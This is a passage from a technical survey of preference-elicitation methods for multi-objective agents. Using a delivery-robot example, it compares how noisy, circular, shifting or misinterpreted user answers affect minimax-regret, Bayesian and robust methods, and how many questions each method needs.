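| Logistic noise, β = 1 | 45% | 35% | 7% | Information gain, volume removal, most ranking methods |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1.2 | 45% | 36% | 6% | Gaussian processes |
| Threshold of 0.5 | "Can't tell" | 0% | 0% | The policy comparisons of Shao and colleagues |

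A method that assumes a fixed error rate treats answers about two nearly equal policies and answers about two very different ones as equally reliable. If people make more mistakes when the policies are close, the method gives too much weight to answers to hard questions and too little to answers to easy ones.

The logistic and Gaussian rows look alike because σ = 1.2 makes the two curves nearly coincide. The curves differ more when one option is far better. With a gap of five points, the chance of a mistake is 0.7% under the logistic model and 0.2% under the Gaussian model. A wrong button press on such a question therefore misleads Gaussian software about four times as badly as logistic software.

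In the threshold model, the user names the better policy if the two utilities differ by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise says that the policies are indistinguishable. The second answer can be enough to identify the best policy if ε is known. With ε = 0.5, a user who can't separate A from C must have a w between 0.58 and 0.65, and B is the best policy throughout that range. But Shao and colleagues assume that ε is unknown to the software. If ε were 2, the same answer would allow any w from 0.46 to 0.77, and A, B or C could be the best policy.

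### How one wrong answer becomes a certainty

Suppose the robot uses minimax regret with current-solution queries. It first asks "B or D?", and this time the user picks D by mistake. Under the logistic model, that happens about 7% of the time.

1. The software concludes that w is at most 4/11, or about 0.36. The true weight is now outside the feasible set.
2. D now has the smallest max regret, 0.82, and its most damaging rival is C. The software asks "D or C?"
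3. The user truthfully picks C, so w must be at least 0.2.
4. C is the best policy for every w from 0.2 to 0.36. The software reports a max regret of zero and stops.

The user gets C, worth 6.6, instead of B, worth 7.2. The real loss is 0.6, but the software has certified a loss of zero.

Further truthful answers couldn't have restored the true weight, though they might have exposed a contradiction. If the user had then picked B over C, no weight would have fitted all three answers. But the software would not have asked about B and C once it was certain. Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, note that a current-solution query always leaves a non-empty feasible set, whichever answer the user gives. This means that the software can never detect a mistake.

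Bayesian software never rules out a weight completely. The table shows how the probabilities it assigns change over the same two answers and two further truthful ones, starting from the four equally likely weights used earlier and with β = 1.

| Answer | w = 0.1 | w = 0.35 | w = 0.6 (true) | w = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "D over B" (wrong) | 61% | 34% | 4% | 0.3% |
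| "C over D" | 45% | 46% | 8% | 0.6% |
| "B over C" | 17% | 59% | 22% | 2% |
| "A over D" | below 0.1% | 15% | 76% | 9% |

After two answers the average weight is 0.26, so a Bayesian robot that had to start work then would also use C and lose the same 0.6. But its estimate would include the chance that it was wrong, which would give it a reason to keep asking. After four answers the average weight is about 0.58, and it would use B.

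### Constraints with some give

One can also keep the feasible set and soften its edges. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed a method for choices such as how a city should allocate scarce housing to homeless people, where they wanted a guarantee on the result but expected some inconsistent answers. When the user prefers x to y, their software requires only that

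w·(x − y) ≥ −ε

where ε is the size of the error in that answer. Each answer has its own ε, and together they may not exceed a fixed budget, Γ.

With Γ = 3, the answer "D over B" rules out only weights above 0.64, so the true weight remains feasible. After "C over D", the software chooses C, with a max regret of 1. This bound holds, since the real loss is 0.6. If the user then picks B over C and A over D, the feasible set becomes 0.38 to 0.64, and the software switches to B, with a loss of at most 0.69. The user in fact loses nothing, but with this much tolerance the answers don't yet prove that.

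The budget has to be large enough to cover the user's errors. This user's error was 2.6 points, so with Γ = 1 the software would have ruled out the true weight just as before. Vayanos and colleagues suggest setting the budget from the typical size of the user's errors. If the random part of each utility has a standard deviation of 0.5, their formula gives a budget of about 3.7 for ten questions at 95% confidence. The budget grows with the square root of the number of questions, so it only doubles for forty questions.

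An older approach limits the number of wrong answers instead of their total size. If the software allows one mistake, the robot's first two answers rule out nothing, because every w from 0 to 1 agrees with at least one of them. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too cautious. At w = 1, picking D over B would be an error of seven points, which a limit on the count permits but a budget of 3 does not. Their own model is not cautious enough, because a user who misreads the screen can make a seven-point error as easily as a small one.

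### What a contradiction can tell the software

A user who ranks options over several rounds may place B above C in one round and below C in the next. Zintgraf and colleagues kept both answers in the data and found no significant difference when they removed such pairs.

In principle, the two contradictory answers contain some information. Under the logistic model, users are most likely to contradict themselves about two options that are nearly equal. If four weights are equally likely at first, hearing "B over C" once and "C over B" once raises the probability of w = 0.35 to 34% and that of w = 0.6 to 38%, while 0.1 and 0.85 fall to 13% and 16%. With a fixed error rate, the contradiction gives no information about the weight, because every weight is consistent with exactly one of the two answers.

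*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) combines this tolerance with regret. It replaces the largest regret with the expected regret, averaged over the software's beliefs about the weights, so that inconsistent answers no longer break the method. However, the method no longer guarantees a limit on the loss, because an expected regret of 0.1 is compatible with a small chance of a very large loss.

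### Regret with degrees of possibility

Adam and Destercke wanted to keep the worst-case guarantee for users who make no mistakes and still cope with those who do. They give each answer a confidence, say 0.7. Weights that agree with the answer keep a possibility of 1, while those that disagree drop to 0.3. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to one. One way to combine several answers is to multiply the possibilities they give to the same weights.

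After the wrong answer "D over B" and the true answer "C over D", weights between 0.2 and 0.36 have a possibility of 1 and all others have 0.3. The software computes a policy's regret as 0.7 times its max regret over the fully possible weights plus 0.3 times its max regret over all weights. For C, this gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. C is still the best choice, but its regret is no longer zero, so the software next asks "C or B?"

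The user picks B. Weights between 0.2 and 0.36 are inconsistent with this answer, so their possibility falls to 0.3, while the possibility of weights of 0.5 or more stays at 0.3. No weight now has a possibility of 1, so no weight fits all the answers. The gap between 1 and the highest remaining possibility measures how serious the conflict is, and here it is 0.7. Probabilities show this less directly, because Bayes' rule rescales them to add up to one after every answer.

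Adam and Destercke tested the method in 200 simulations, each with 30 options and four objectives scored from 0 to 1. The simulated users answered at random 30% of the time, so about 15% of their answers were wrong. The software stopped when it detected a conflict or after 15 questions.

| Confidence in each answer | Average real regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard cuts) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |
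| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |

Moderate doubt about the user's answers more than halved the loss. The exact level of doubt mattered little, which helps because nobody knows a user's error rate in advance. The software sometimes found a conflict as early as the third question.

Lower confidence makes the calculated regret fall more slowly, so a careful user has to answer more questions before it is low enough for the software to stop asking. The calculated regret is guaranteed to be an upper limit on the real loss only while the answers agree with each other. Adam and Destercke leave open whether to handle a conflict by discarding an answer or by trying a different kind of utility.

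*Preference Elicitation with Uncertainty* (Guillot and Destercke, 2019) introduced a similar method earlier, based on belief functions, which assign belief to sets of weights instead of single weights. This method also allows users to contradict themselves and detects when they do. The possibilistic version needs less computation, mainly because its sets are nested.

### When something garbles the answers

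Even when a user answers perfectly, the system may misinterpret the answer. For example, a language model that extracts priorities from a hotel request might get them wrong. Cao and colleagues study this kind of error in rankings of objectives. They assume that the ranking reflects the user's real weights with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, it reflects the same weights attached to the wrong objectives, and an adversary may choose which weight goes with which objective.

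They prove that no method can learn the weights reliably as ε approaches one half. The reason is easiest to see with two objectives. If half of the rankings have speed and care swapped, a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produces exactly the same data as one with 0.4 and 0.6. Below one half, the average error of any method is at least of the order of

1 / ((1 − 2ε)√(DL))

where D is the number of objectives and L the number of rankings. The factor 1 − 2ε is 0.6 when a fifth of the rankings are corrupted and 0.2 when two fifths are, so the same accuracy becomes much more expensive.

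Their remedy gives each ranking its own correction, a vector that the software can add to the weights to explain that ranking alone. A penalty on the size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero, since a ranking that fits the common weights needs none. A badly corrupted ranking gets a large correction and so hardly affects the estimate. Without corruption, the total regret over T rounds grows as √(T log T). Corruption adds a term that grows as √(εT) log T, which is negligible only if ε is small, of the order of 1/log T. If a constant share of the rankings is corrupted, the proven upper bound on the error in the weights doesn't shrink to zero, however many rankings arrive.

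In Cao and colleagues' simulations with ε = 0.2, the method still had lower regret than all the alternatives. They also had language models play both the users and the assistant, but no people took part. As ε rises, the method relies more on the user's feedback on the options received, which is its other source of information. A robot that learns only from rankings would not have this second source.

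### Do people follow the logistic model?

The logistic model predicts that a person's odds multiply across comparisons, which one can check by asking them the same questions many times. If the robot's user picks B over C with odds of 1.82 to 1, and C over A with odds of 1.22 to 1, the model predicts they will pick B over A with odds of 2.23 to 1, or 69% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that developers often fit the model without knowing whether the preferences behind their data have this structure. The paper works out mathematically which preferences do, but doesn't test people.

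People make errors. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people to choose between pairs of gambles and later gave them the same pairs. About a quarter of the answers changed. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 15%, also the rate that Wilde and colleagues assumed. But choosing between gambles is unusually hard, so the error rate for comparing policies could be lower.

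Recent tests on people have focused more on the inputs to the curve than on its shape. Preference-based reinforcement learning usually assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the total reward in each. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) compared this assumption with a logistic model in which people judge how far each clip's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The second model described people's choices better. For example, one clip might show the delivery robot driving straight towards a customer and end just before it arrives. Another might show the robot handing over a parcel and then driving off in the wrong direction. The second clip contains more reward, but a sensible person may well prefer the first.

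A developer can also try to change how people answer instead of changing the preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran three studies in which they showed people the quantities a model uses, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. All three methods brought people's choices closer to the chosen model. This could make the learned rewards more accurate, but it works only if somebody already knows which quantities to display or can explain the rule. A user who is still working out what they want from a robot might adopt the rule they were taught.

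### Preferences that go in circles

Every response model so far adds errors to a fixed utility. A person with no fixed utility is a harder problem.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Each gamble showed the chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost the same. Several participants chose the larger prize whenever they compared neighbours, but the better chance when they compared the two ends. No utility function can produce these preferences, because they form a cycle.

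A robot's user could do the same without being careless. Suppose three policies score (9, 4), (8, 5.5) and (7, 7) for speed and care, and the user ignores differences in care of less than two points. They prefer the first to the second and the second to the third because of speed, but prefer the third to the first because it scores three points higher on care. If software compares each winner with one new option, its final choice then depends on the order: the third policy wins if it starts with the first two, and the first wins if it starts with the last two.

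Researchers dispute how common this is. Tversky selected his eight main participants from 18 volunteers because their early answers suggested such a pattern. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raised the more basic objection that a person might have an orderly ranking at every moment but not always the same one. If a user's ranking of the three policies P, Q and R is PQR a third of the time, QRP a third of the time and RPQ the rest, they pick P over Q, Q over R and R over P, each two thirds of the time. The totals form a cycle although no single ranking does. Regenwetter and colleagues also collected new data with similar gambles, and nearly all of their participants' choices were consistent with shifting rankings of this kind.

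If this reply is right, the methods can still assume that the user's preferences are transitive, but not that the user has a fixed utility. The robot's software should then estimate a mixture of weights, as some Bayesian methods do.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between a bet with a likely small win and a bet with an unlikely large one, and state a price for each. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the large-win bet every time they had chosen the small-win bet. People seem to focus on the chances when they choose and on the money when they set a price. Grether and Plott (1979), two economists, suspected that the effect came from weak incentives or confusion, but they still found it when they repeated the experiment with controls for both.

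An agent should therefore be careful about mixing forms of question. If the robot's user rates some policies and compares others, the answers may conflict even though the user made no mistake in either. Asking only for comparisons avoids this conflict, and comparisons also resemble the robot's own task of picking one policy over the others. These advantages don't show that comparisons reveal the user's "real" preference and ratings a false one.

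The set of options can also influence a choice. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that people choose an option more often when the list includes a third option that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. For the robot, a policy worth (7, 5) would be such an option. B is better on both objectives, while C is gentler but slower, so adding the policy could push users from C towards B. The Plackett–Luce model rules this out, since it keeps the odds between B and C at 1.82 to 1 whatever else is on the list. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or had direct experience of the options instead of reading numbers. It may therefore matter more for a table of scores than for videos of the robot, and it can't arise in the same way when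 the user sees only two options.

### Preferences that change

A user may also change their mind for good reasons. Suppose the robot's user moves from a busy office to a retirement home, and w falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Software that has narrowed w to between 0.5 and 0.71 will keep using B without asking again, although C is now the right policy.

Bayesian software would eventually adjust to a change in the user's preferences, but the more it has learned, the longer this takes. When the only two candidate weights are 0.6 and 0.35, each answer of "B over C" multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.35 by about 2.2. If the user has picked B ten more times than C before the change, they have to pick C about 12 times afterwards before 0.35 becomes the more likely weight. The software can discount old answers, for example by halving their influence every month, but then a user whose preferences never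 change has to keep answering questions to maintain the same accuracy.

Cao and colleagues allow a user's weights to vary from round to round, but only at random around a fixed average. This assumption fits passing moods better than a change of circumstances. Zintgraf and colleagues cite evidence that people's scores shift with their mood and even the weather, while comparisons are usually more stable over time. That makes sense if a good mood raises every policy's score by about the same amount, because the increase then cancels out. Comparisons wouldn't help if a bad morning made the user impatient, since impatience changes the trade-off itself.

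### Errors that don't average out

Wilde and colleagues say a user might depart from their model because the options are very similar or because the user cares about something the model leaves out. They treat both as noise, but the second causes systematic departures rather than random ones.

Suppose policy B runs the robot's motor at a speed that makes it whine. The whine lowers B's value to the user by one point, but the software's model doesn't include it. The user now values B at 6.2, C at 6.6, A at 6.4 and D at 4.6. If they never make a mistake, they pick C over B, which implies in the software's model that w is at most 0.5. They also pick A over B, which implies that w is at least 0.71. No value of w meets both limits, so hard cuts leave no feasible weights.

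Bayesian software continues despite the conflict and treats it as random error. If this user answers with logistic noise and the software asks about all six pairs equally often, its estimate of w settles at about 0.59. It therefore uses B, which is the user's third choice and is worth 0.4 points less to them than C. More answers only increase the software's confidence in a weight that gives the wrong policy.

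Repeating questions can show whether a user's answers conflict because of carelessness or a missing objective. A careless user gives different answers to the same question, but the majority answer converges on their true preference. If an objective is missing, the user keeps giving the same answer to each question, and the conflict is between answers to different questions. The distinction is less clear with real people, who remember their earlier answers and may repeat a mistake to seem consistent.

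A high value on Adam and Destercke's conflict measure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself identify the cause. In one of their tests, the software assumed a weighted sum, but the simulated users put most of the weight on whichever objective an option did worst on. The measure rose quickly, but it also rose for users who answered entirely at random. It took longer to detect users whose utility was close to a weighted sum.

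A more flexible utility would hide this problem. A Gaussian process over speed and care could learn that B is worth less than C and A, since it doesn't have to fit a single w. But it would link the low value to B's speed and care scores. If the engineers fitted a quieter motor, the software would still avoid B and any new policy with similar scores.

### What comparisons can reveal about unknown objectives

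An ordinary choice between two options can't reveal much about separate objectives, because it depends only on the total utility of each option. A fast, rough robot can have the same total as a slow, gentle one. This makes it hard for an engineer who suspects a missing objective to recover it from the user's answers.

Drago and colleagues let users call two options "incomparable", and these answers can reveal more. In their model, the chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences between the options across the objectives, and the chance of an "incomparable" answer depends on how widely those differences are spread. Suppose one option is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on care, after scaling both by how much the user values them. The differences sum to zero, as they would for two identical options, but their spread is large, so the user is likely to call the options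 incomparable.

Given unlimited answers to a sufficiently varied set of questions, they prove the following:

- The total utility of every trajectory can always be recovered, up to a constant that doesn't affect any comparison.
- With two objectives, the separate rewards can be recovered except for which one is which and how strongly they conflict. The strength is uncertain because a large conflict and a user who is very sensitive to conflict produce the same answers.
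- With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

The third result holds because the answers depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. Differences of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) both add up to zero and have the same spread. In the first, the user gains on one objective and gives up a little of the other two. In the second, the user gains on one objective and gives up a lot of another but none of the third. Comparisons of this kind cannot show which trade the user is facing, however many the user answers.

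This limits what the agent can safely do with the learned objectives. It can always find the policy with the highest total across the objectives. With two objectives, any policy it finds by weighting the learned rewards is also optimal for some weighting of the real ones, but it may miss policies that strongly favour one objective. With three, policies found using very unequal weights may be only approximately Pareto optimal. With more than three, even approximate Pareto optimality is guaranteed only for weights close to equal.

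More data doesn't solve every practical problem either. Drago and colleagues show that with two or more objectives, the fitting problem for any response model with the properties they want can have several local solutions. Software may return one that isn't the best, and their upper bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink as more answers arrive. They give a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives but leave the three-objective case open.

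To learn about separate objectives, Adikari and colleagues ask a person to judge under slightly different priorities each time. If the person always judged by their own priorities, the answers would constrain only one combination of the objectives. Varying the priorities constrains other combinations too. The simulated teachers in the study could make these shifts perfectly, but real people might struggle.

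Some evidence suggests that people should be allowed to decline a comparison, even if the software ignores their reason. In *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) let some participants pay a small cost to postpone a choice between real goods and forced others to choose. Voluntary choices were generally more consistent. Many preference-learning systems discard a pair that the user can't decide on, which avoids forcing an arbitrary choice and recording it as a preference. Discarding the pair wastes information if the user is torn between objectives, but a user may also say "incomparable" because the clip was too short or the question was unclear.

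Drago and colleagues note that even the number of objectives is hard to infer from the answers. Finding the smallest number that explains a set of preferences is computationally hard, and just deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. An engineer would do better to ask the user why they keep rejecting B, and then measure the noise.

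## How many questions each method needs

If an agent chooses among N policies by asking yes-or-no questions, and each policy is the best one for some user, the interview must be able to end in N different ways. Because n answers allow at most 2ⁿ endings, some users will have to answer at least log₂ N questions, rounded up, even if nobody makes a mistake. The minimum is two questions for the delivery robot's original four policies, 10 for a thousand policies and 20 for a million.

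This lower bound applies to the worst case, and some users can finish sooner. If the robot starts with "A or B?", users who pick A need no more questions, but those who pick B still have three policies to choose from.

The floor also assumes that each question has two possible answers. Drago and colleagues accept four: the first option, the second, equally good, and incomparable. An answer with four options can provide up to two bits, which would halve the floor. In practice, indecision often makes an interview longer, because many systems discard pairs the user can't decide on. If a user can't decide on one pair in three, collecting 60 answers takes 90 questions.

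### Why a weighted sum lowers the cost

If the agent assumes nothing about the user's utility, it needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N policies, because it can't rule out a policy until that policy loses a comparison, and each comparison has only one loser. For a thousand policies, that means 999 questions, compared with the lower bound of 10.

If utility is a weighted sum, an answer about two policies can eliminate others as well. With two objectives, this is enough to reach the minimum number of questions. The software removes any policy that is never best and sorts the rest by speed. Each remaining policy is best over one range of w, and the ranges come in the same order as the policies. Asking the user to compare the two middle policies therefore eliminates half the list, which is why the robot could start with "B or C?" and finish in two questions instead of three.

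With more objectives, it helps to count the possible rankings. Each pair of policies makes one cut through the space of weights, and all the users between the same cuts rank the policies identically. If there are d unknown weights (one fewer than the number of objectives), m cuts divide the space into at most

1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 + …

regions, where the sum has d + 1 terms. The robot has one unknown weight and six pairs, so there could be at most seven rankings. Two of the cuts coincide at 0.5, which leaves six.

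For 100 policies and three objectives, there are 4,950 cuts and at most about 12 million rankings. Without the weighted sum, there would be about 10¹⁵⁸ rankings. The weighted sum therefore reduces the minimum number of answers needed to learn the whole ranking from 525 to about 24. In general, with N policies and d unknown weights, the number of rankings grows no faster than N²ᵈ, so its logarithm grows only as d log N. Doubling the number of unknown weights roughly doubles the number of answers needed, while doubling the number of policies adds only a few.

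An agent benefits from this only if it chooses its questions. If it picks pairs at random, it has to ask about almost all of them to learn the whole ranking, even though earlier answers already imply most of the later ones. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that skips these redundant questions by asking only about pairs whose cut passes through the feasible set.

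The saving disappears if there are as many objectives as policies. Suppose each of four policies does well on a different one of four objectives and scores zero on the rest. The utility of each policy is then a multiple of one weight, and the weights can come in any order, so the agent needs three comparisons again.

The simulated route planners of Benabbou and Perny fit this pattern. With three kinds of cost, enlarging the network from 100 places to 500 raised the number of questions about finished routes only from 6.5 to 8.3, although the number of routes can grow exponentially with network size. On networks of 200 places, going from two kinds of cost to five raised the number of questions from 3.5 to 13.1. On those networks, the planners needed 3.3 to 3.5 answers per unknown weight in every case.

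### Learning the weights themselves

An agent that wants accurate weights faces a different floor, because there are infinitely many possible weights. Canal and colleagues suppose that a user's preferences consist of d numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length one. They prove that after i answers, the average squared error of any estimate, summed over the d numbers, is at least

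d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

however cleverly the software chooses its questions. Halving the typical error therefore takes at least d more answers, or one for each unknown number. A typical error of 0.01 takes at least 4.6 answers per number, which comes to 10 answers for two numbers and 46 for ten. The proof relies on the fact that a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so the floor also applies to users who make mistakes, though they will usually need many more questions.

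Until recently, it was unclear how close methods that narrow a feasible set come to such a rate. Nobody had shown how fast the set shrinks, according to Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. The standard method designs each question without controlling how the answer will cut the set, so successive cuts can be nearly parallel. This leaves a long, thin set in which some weights are still very uncertain.

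Wei and colleagues choose the cuts first. Their software finds the smallest ball that contains the feasible set and cuts through its centre in several perpendicular directions, one for each unknown weight. It then solves linear equations to construct a pair of options for each cut. With two unknown weights, the ball is a circle, and two perpendicular cuts leave at most a quarter of it, which fits inside a circle 0.71 times as wide. Every two answers therefore narrow the circle by at least 29%, and 28 answers make it at least a hundred times narrower.

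In experiments with weighted sums, the new method converged about as well as the standard one, so its advantage is the guarantee rather than fewer questions. It also assumes that the user makes no errors and is willing to compare hypothetical options, which the agent may be unable to deliver.

### The basis-policy algorithm

Shao and colleagues find the weights by asking about policies the agent can carry out, some of them mixed with doing nothing. Their algorithm has four steps, shown here for the robot's original policies and the user with w = 0.6:

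1. **Find a benchmark.** The software computes the best policy for each objective and asks the user to compare them, keeping the winner each time. A is best for speed and D for care. The user prefers A, by 6.4 to 4.6.
2. **Build a basis.** The software adds policies until every other value vector is a combination of theirs. Each time, it picks the policy that extends furthest in a direction the others don't cover. At right angles to A's value vector, D extends 9.9 units, C 8.5 and B 5.2, so the software adds D. This step needs no questions.
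3. **Measure each basis policy against the benchmark.** The software searches by bisection for the ratio of D's utility to A's, which is really 0.72. The user prefers A to D on half the days, so the ratio is below 2, and the first step already showed that it is below 1. The user prefers D to A on half the days, so the ratio is above 0.5. Next the software offers D or A on three days out of four. These are worth 4.6 and 4.8. If the user can't notice a difference of less than 0.25, they call the two indistinguishable, and the search stops at 0.75.
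4. **Solve for the weights.** If D is worth 0.75 times as much as A, then 10 − 9w = 0.75(1 + 9w), so w is about 0.59. The software chooses B.

This took four questions, twice as many as choosing directly among the four policies. But it also gave the engineers an estimate of the weight, and they can use this estimate when they add new policies.

With k objectives, the algorithm needs O(k log(k/ε)) comparisons, where ε is the largest difference in utility that the user fails to notice. The notation leaves out a constant factor. Halving ε adds about one question per ratio. Canal and colleagues' lower bound grows at the same rate, so there is little room to reduce the number of questions.

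The guarantee about the resulting policy is much weaker. In the first theorem, the utility the user loses is at most of the order of

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) · ε^(1/3)

where d is now the number of policies in the basis, which is at most k. Because of the cube root, ε has to be eight times smaller to halve this limit. That would add only about three questions per ratio, but the agent can't make ε smaller by asking more, because ε describes how well the user can tell policies apart. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better method could replace the cube root with something that shrinks faster.

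The other factor grows exponentially with the size of the basis. To see why, suppose three basis policies have value vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01). The user can't distinguish the first from the third, so the estimate of the third weight may be far off, and solving the equations can spread such errors to the other weights. But the software chose the third policy because no other policy extends further in the third direction. If no policy can offer more than 0.01 there, the third weight hardly affects which policy is best.

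The second theorem uses this observation. The software ignores directions in which every policy has only a small component, and the limit on the loss becomes

k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3)

If the basis size equals the number of objectives, going from two objectives to ten multiplies the first limit by more than three million and the second by about 33. The software has to set the threshold for "small" in advance, and the right threshold depends on ε. It can estimate ε by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of itself until the user can't tell the difference.

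### What wrong answers cost

If each answer is right 80% of the time, it provides at most 0.28 bits instead of one. Reliably identifying the best of a thousand policies then takes about 36 answers instead of 10, even with ideal questions.

A simple remedy is to repeat each question and accept the majority answer. Canal and colleagues note that the earlier method does this. If the repeats are independent, the majority of seven answers is right about 97% of the time. But a search with ten different questions needs all ten majorities to be right, which happens only 71% of the time. Raising this to 95% requires asking each question 15 times, for 150 answers in total.

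Repeating questions is inefficient partly because easy questions are repeated as often as hard ones. It also misses the chance to ask a better question. For the robot, "B or C?" and "A or D?" both test whether w is above 0.5, but the user answers the second more reliably. Under the logistic model with β = 1, the majority of seven answers to "B or C?" is right 79% of the time, while the majority of three answers to "A or D?" is right 95% of the time. Bayesian methods can choose the more reliable question because they estimate how reliable each answer will be before asking.

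All these figures assume that mistakes are independent, but when the same person answers a question repeatedly, they aren't. Someone who misread "care" as the cost of maintenance will probably misread it every time, and people who remember their first answer may stick to it. Suppose the user is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of these mistakes come from the one question in ten that they always answer wrongly. Seven repeats then raise accuracy to only 90%, and more repeats can't raise it above that. Asking seven people would make the mistakes more independent, but each person would have different weights.

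Simulated users usually make a new random error in each answer, so experiments with them probably overstate how much repeating a question helps.

Errors are also costly when the agent can't choose the questions. Cao and colleagues, who learn from the priorities that users mention in their requests, prove that the error in the relative weights is at most of the order of

D √(log t / (mt))

after t requests that each name m of the D objectives. A user who names three priorities each time therefore provides about as much information as one who names a single priority in three times as many requests. But halving this limit takes roughly four times as many requests, whereas an agent that bisects with error-free answers needs only one more question per unknown weight.

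### Finding a good policy and proving it good

An agent often has a good policy long before it can be sure the policy is good. The robot's minimax-regret choice was already B before the first question, and it used all three answers to prove that B was best.

Proving that a policy is best takes a minimum number of answers, however well the questions are chosen. If the policy is best only in a region that doesn't touch the edge of the weight space, as B is for w between 0.5 and 0.71, the answers have to enclose the feasible set on every side. With two objectives, this takes at least two answers, one to bound the set on the left and one on the right. With three objectives it takes at least three, which form a triangle, and with k objectives it takes at least k. But A is best all the way up to w = 1, so the single answer "A over B" is enough to prove it best.

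Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, measured the difference on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Their software used current-solution queries, which asked whether a reward was at least some amount. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions, but needed nearly twice as many, though still under 100, to bring the max regret to zero. The gap was smaller in Benabbou and Lust's experiments with networks, where finding the best solution took about 39 questions and proving it was the best took ten more.

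Proving a policy optimal still doesn't require learning all the rewards. When Regan and Boutilier's software finished, the ranges of possible rewards were on average 68% as wide as at the start. Another strategy, which always halved the widest range, cut them to 16% of their original width but reduced regret more slowly. Its questions revealed much more about the rewards, but a lot of that information was irrelevant to the choice of policy.

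The figure of fewer than 50 questions can be measured only in a simulation, where the experimenters know the true rewards and can check the policy after every answer. With a real user, the agent can't check whether its policy is already good. It can keep asking until it can prove that the policy is good, accept some remaining regret, or let the user decide when to stop, as Zintgraf and colleagues did with the Amsterdam traffic experts.

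### The counts side by side

The table collects results from each family of methods. In the errors column, "none" means the method assumes the user never makes a mistake.

| Method | Question | Problem | Number of questions | Stopping point or guarantee | Computing | Errors allowed | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Value Iteration, improved | Which bag of rewards? | 90 states, 10 actions | 66 | Nearly optimal policy | Many small linear programs | None | Simulated |
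| Wei and colleagues | Which invented option? | 2 unknown weights | At most 28 to narrow the set a hundredfold | Feasible set reaches a chosen size | Enclosing ball and linear equations | None | Simulated |
| Regan and Boutilier, small problem | Is this reward at least b? | 50 unknown rewards | Under 50 to find, under 100 to prove | Max regret of zero | Hard optimisation | None | Simulated |
| Regan and Boutilier, server problem | Is this reward at least b? | 90 states, 10 actions | About 200 | Max regret near zero | Under 3 seconds per regret calculation, approximate | None | Simulated |
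| Benabbou and Perny | Which finished route? | 200 places, 5 kinds of cost | 13 | Max regret below 0.01 | 10 hours | None | Simulated |
| Shao and colleagues | Which policy, with one diluted? | k objectives | O(k log(k/ε)) | Loss of order k^(13/6) ε^(1/3) | Up to about k² planning problems | Can't notice differences up to ε | None, proofs only |
| Information gain (Bıyık and colleagues) | Which trajectory? | Two simulated tasks and a robot arm | 15 | Fixed number, no guarantee | Sampling weights and scoring pairs | Logistic | 12 to 15 real people per task |
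| Maximum regret (Wilde and colleagues) | Which path? | 19 weights | 5 for a near-zero error in almost all runs | Fixed at 10, no guarantee | Best paths computed in advance | Fixed rate of 15% | Simulated |
| Gaussian process (Zintgraf and colleagues) | Which setting, or rank them all | 75 settings, 11 objectives | 20 to 22 pairs, or 8 to 12 rankings | User is satisfied | Model update after each answer | Gaussian | 2 real experts |

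No row in the table combines real users with a proof that the final policy is nearly optimal. The methods with the strongest guarantees assume error-free answers, and the tests with real people ended after a fixed number of questions or when the user wanted to stop.

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which methods based on cutting a feasible set assume error-free answers, while Bayesian methods take a lot of computation. The amount of computation depends on the size of the problem. Canal and colleagues estimate that the work of choosing a question by information gain grows with the product of the numbers of unknowns, sampled weights and pairs. With five unknowns, 1,000 samples and every pair from 1,000 policies, that is about 2.5 billion steps per question, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. With 10,000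 policies, there are a hundred times as many pairs, and the software would have to leave most of them out. Minimax regret isn't always faster, as Benabbou and Perny's ten hours show.

### Why the smallest number doesn't win

Two rows of the table concern almost the same problem. Regan and Boutilier's server task and the one in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* both have two servers, three units of resources and three levels of demand. Regan and Boutilier's method needed about 200 questions, and the other, which compares bags of rewards, needed 66. These counts don't by themselves show that the second method is three times as efficient.

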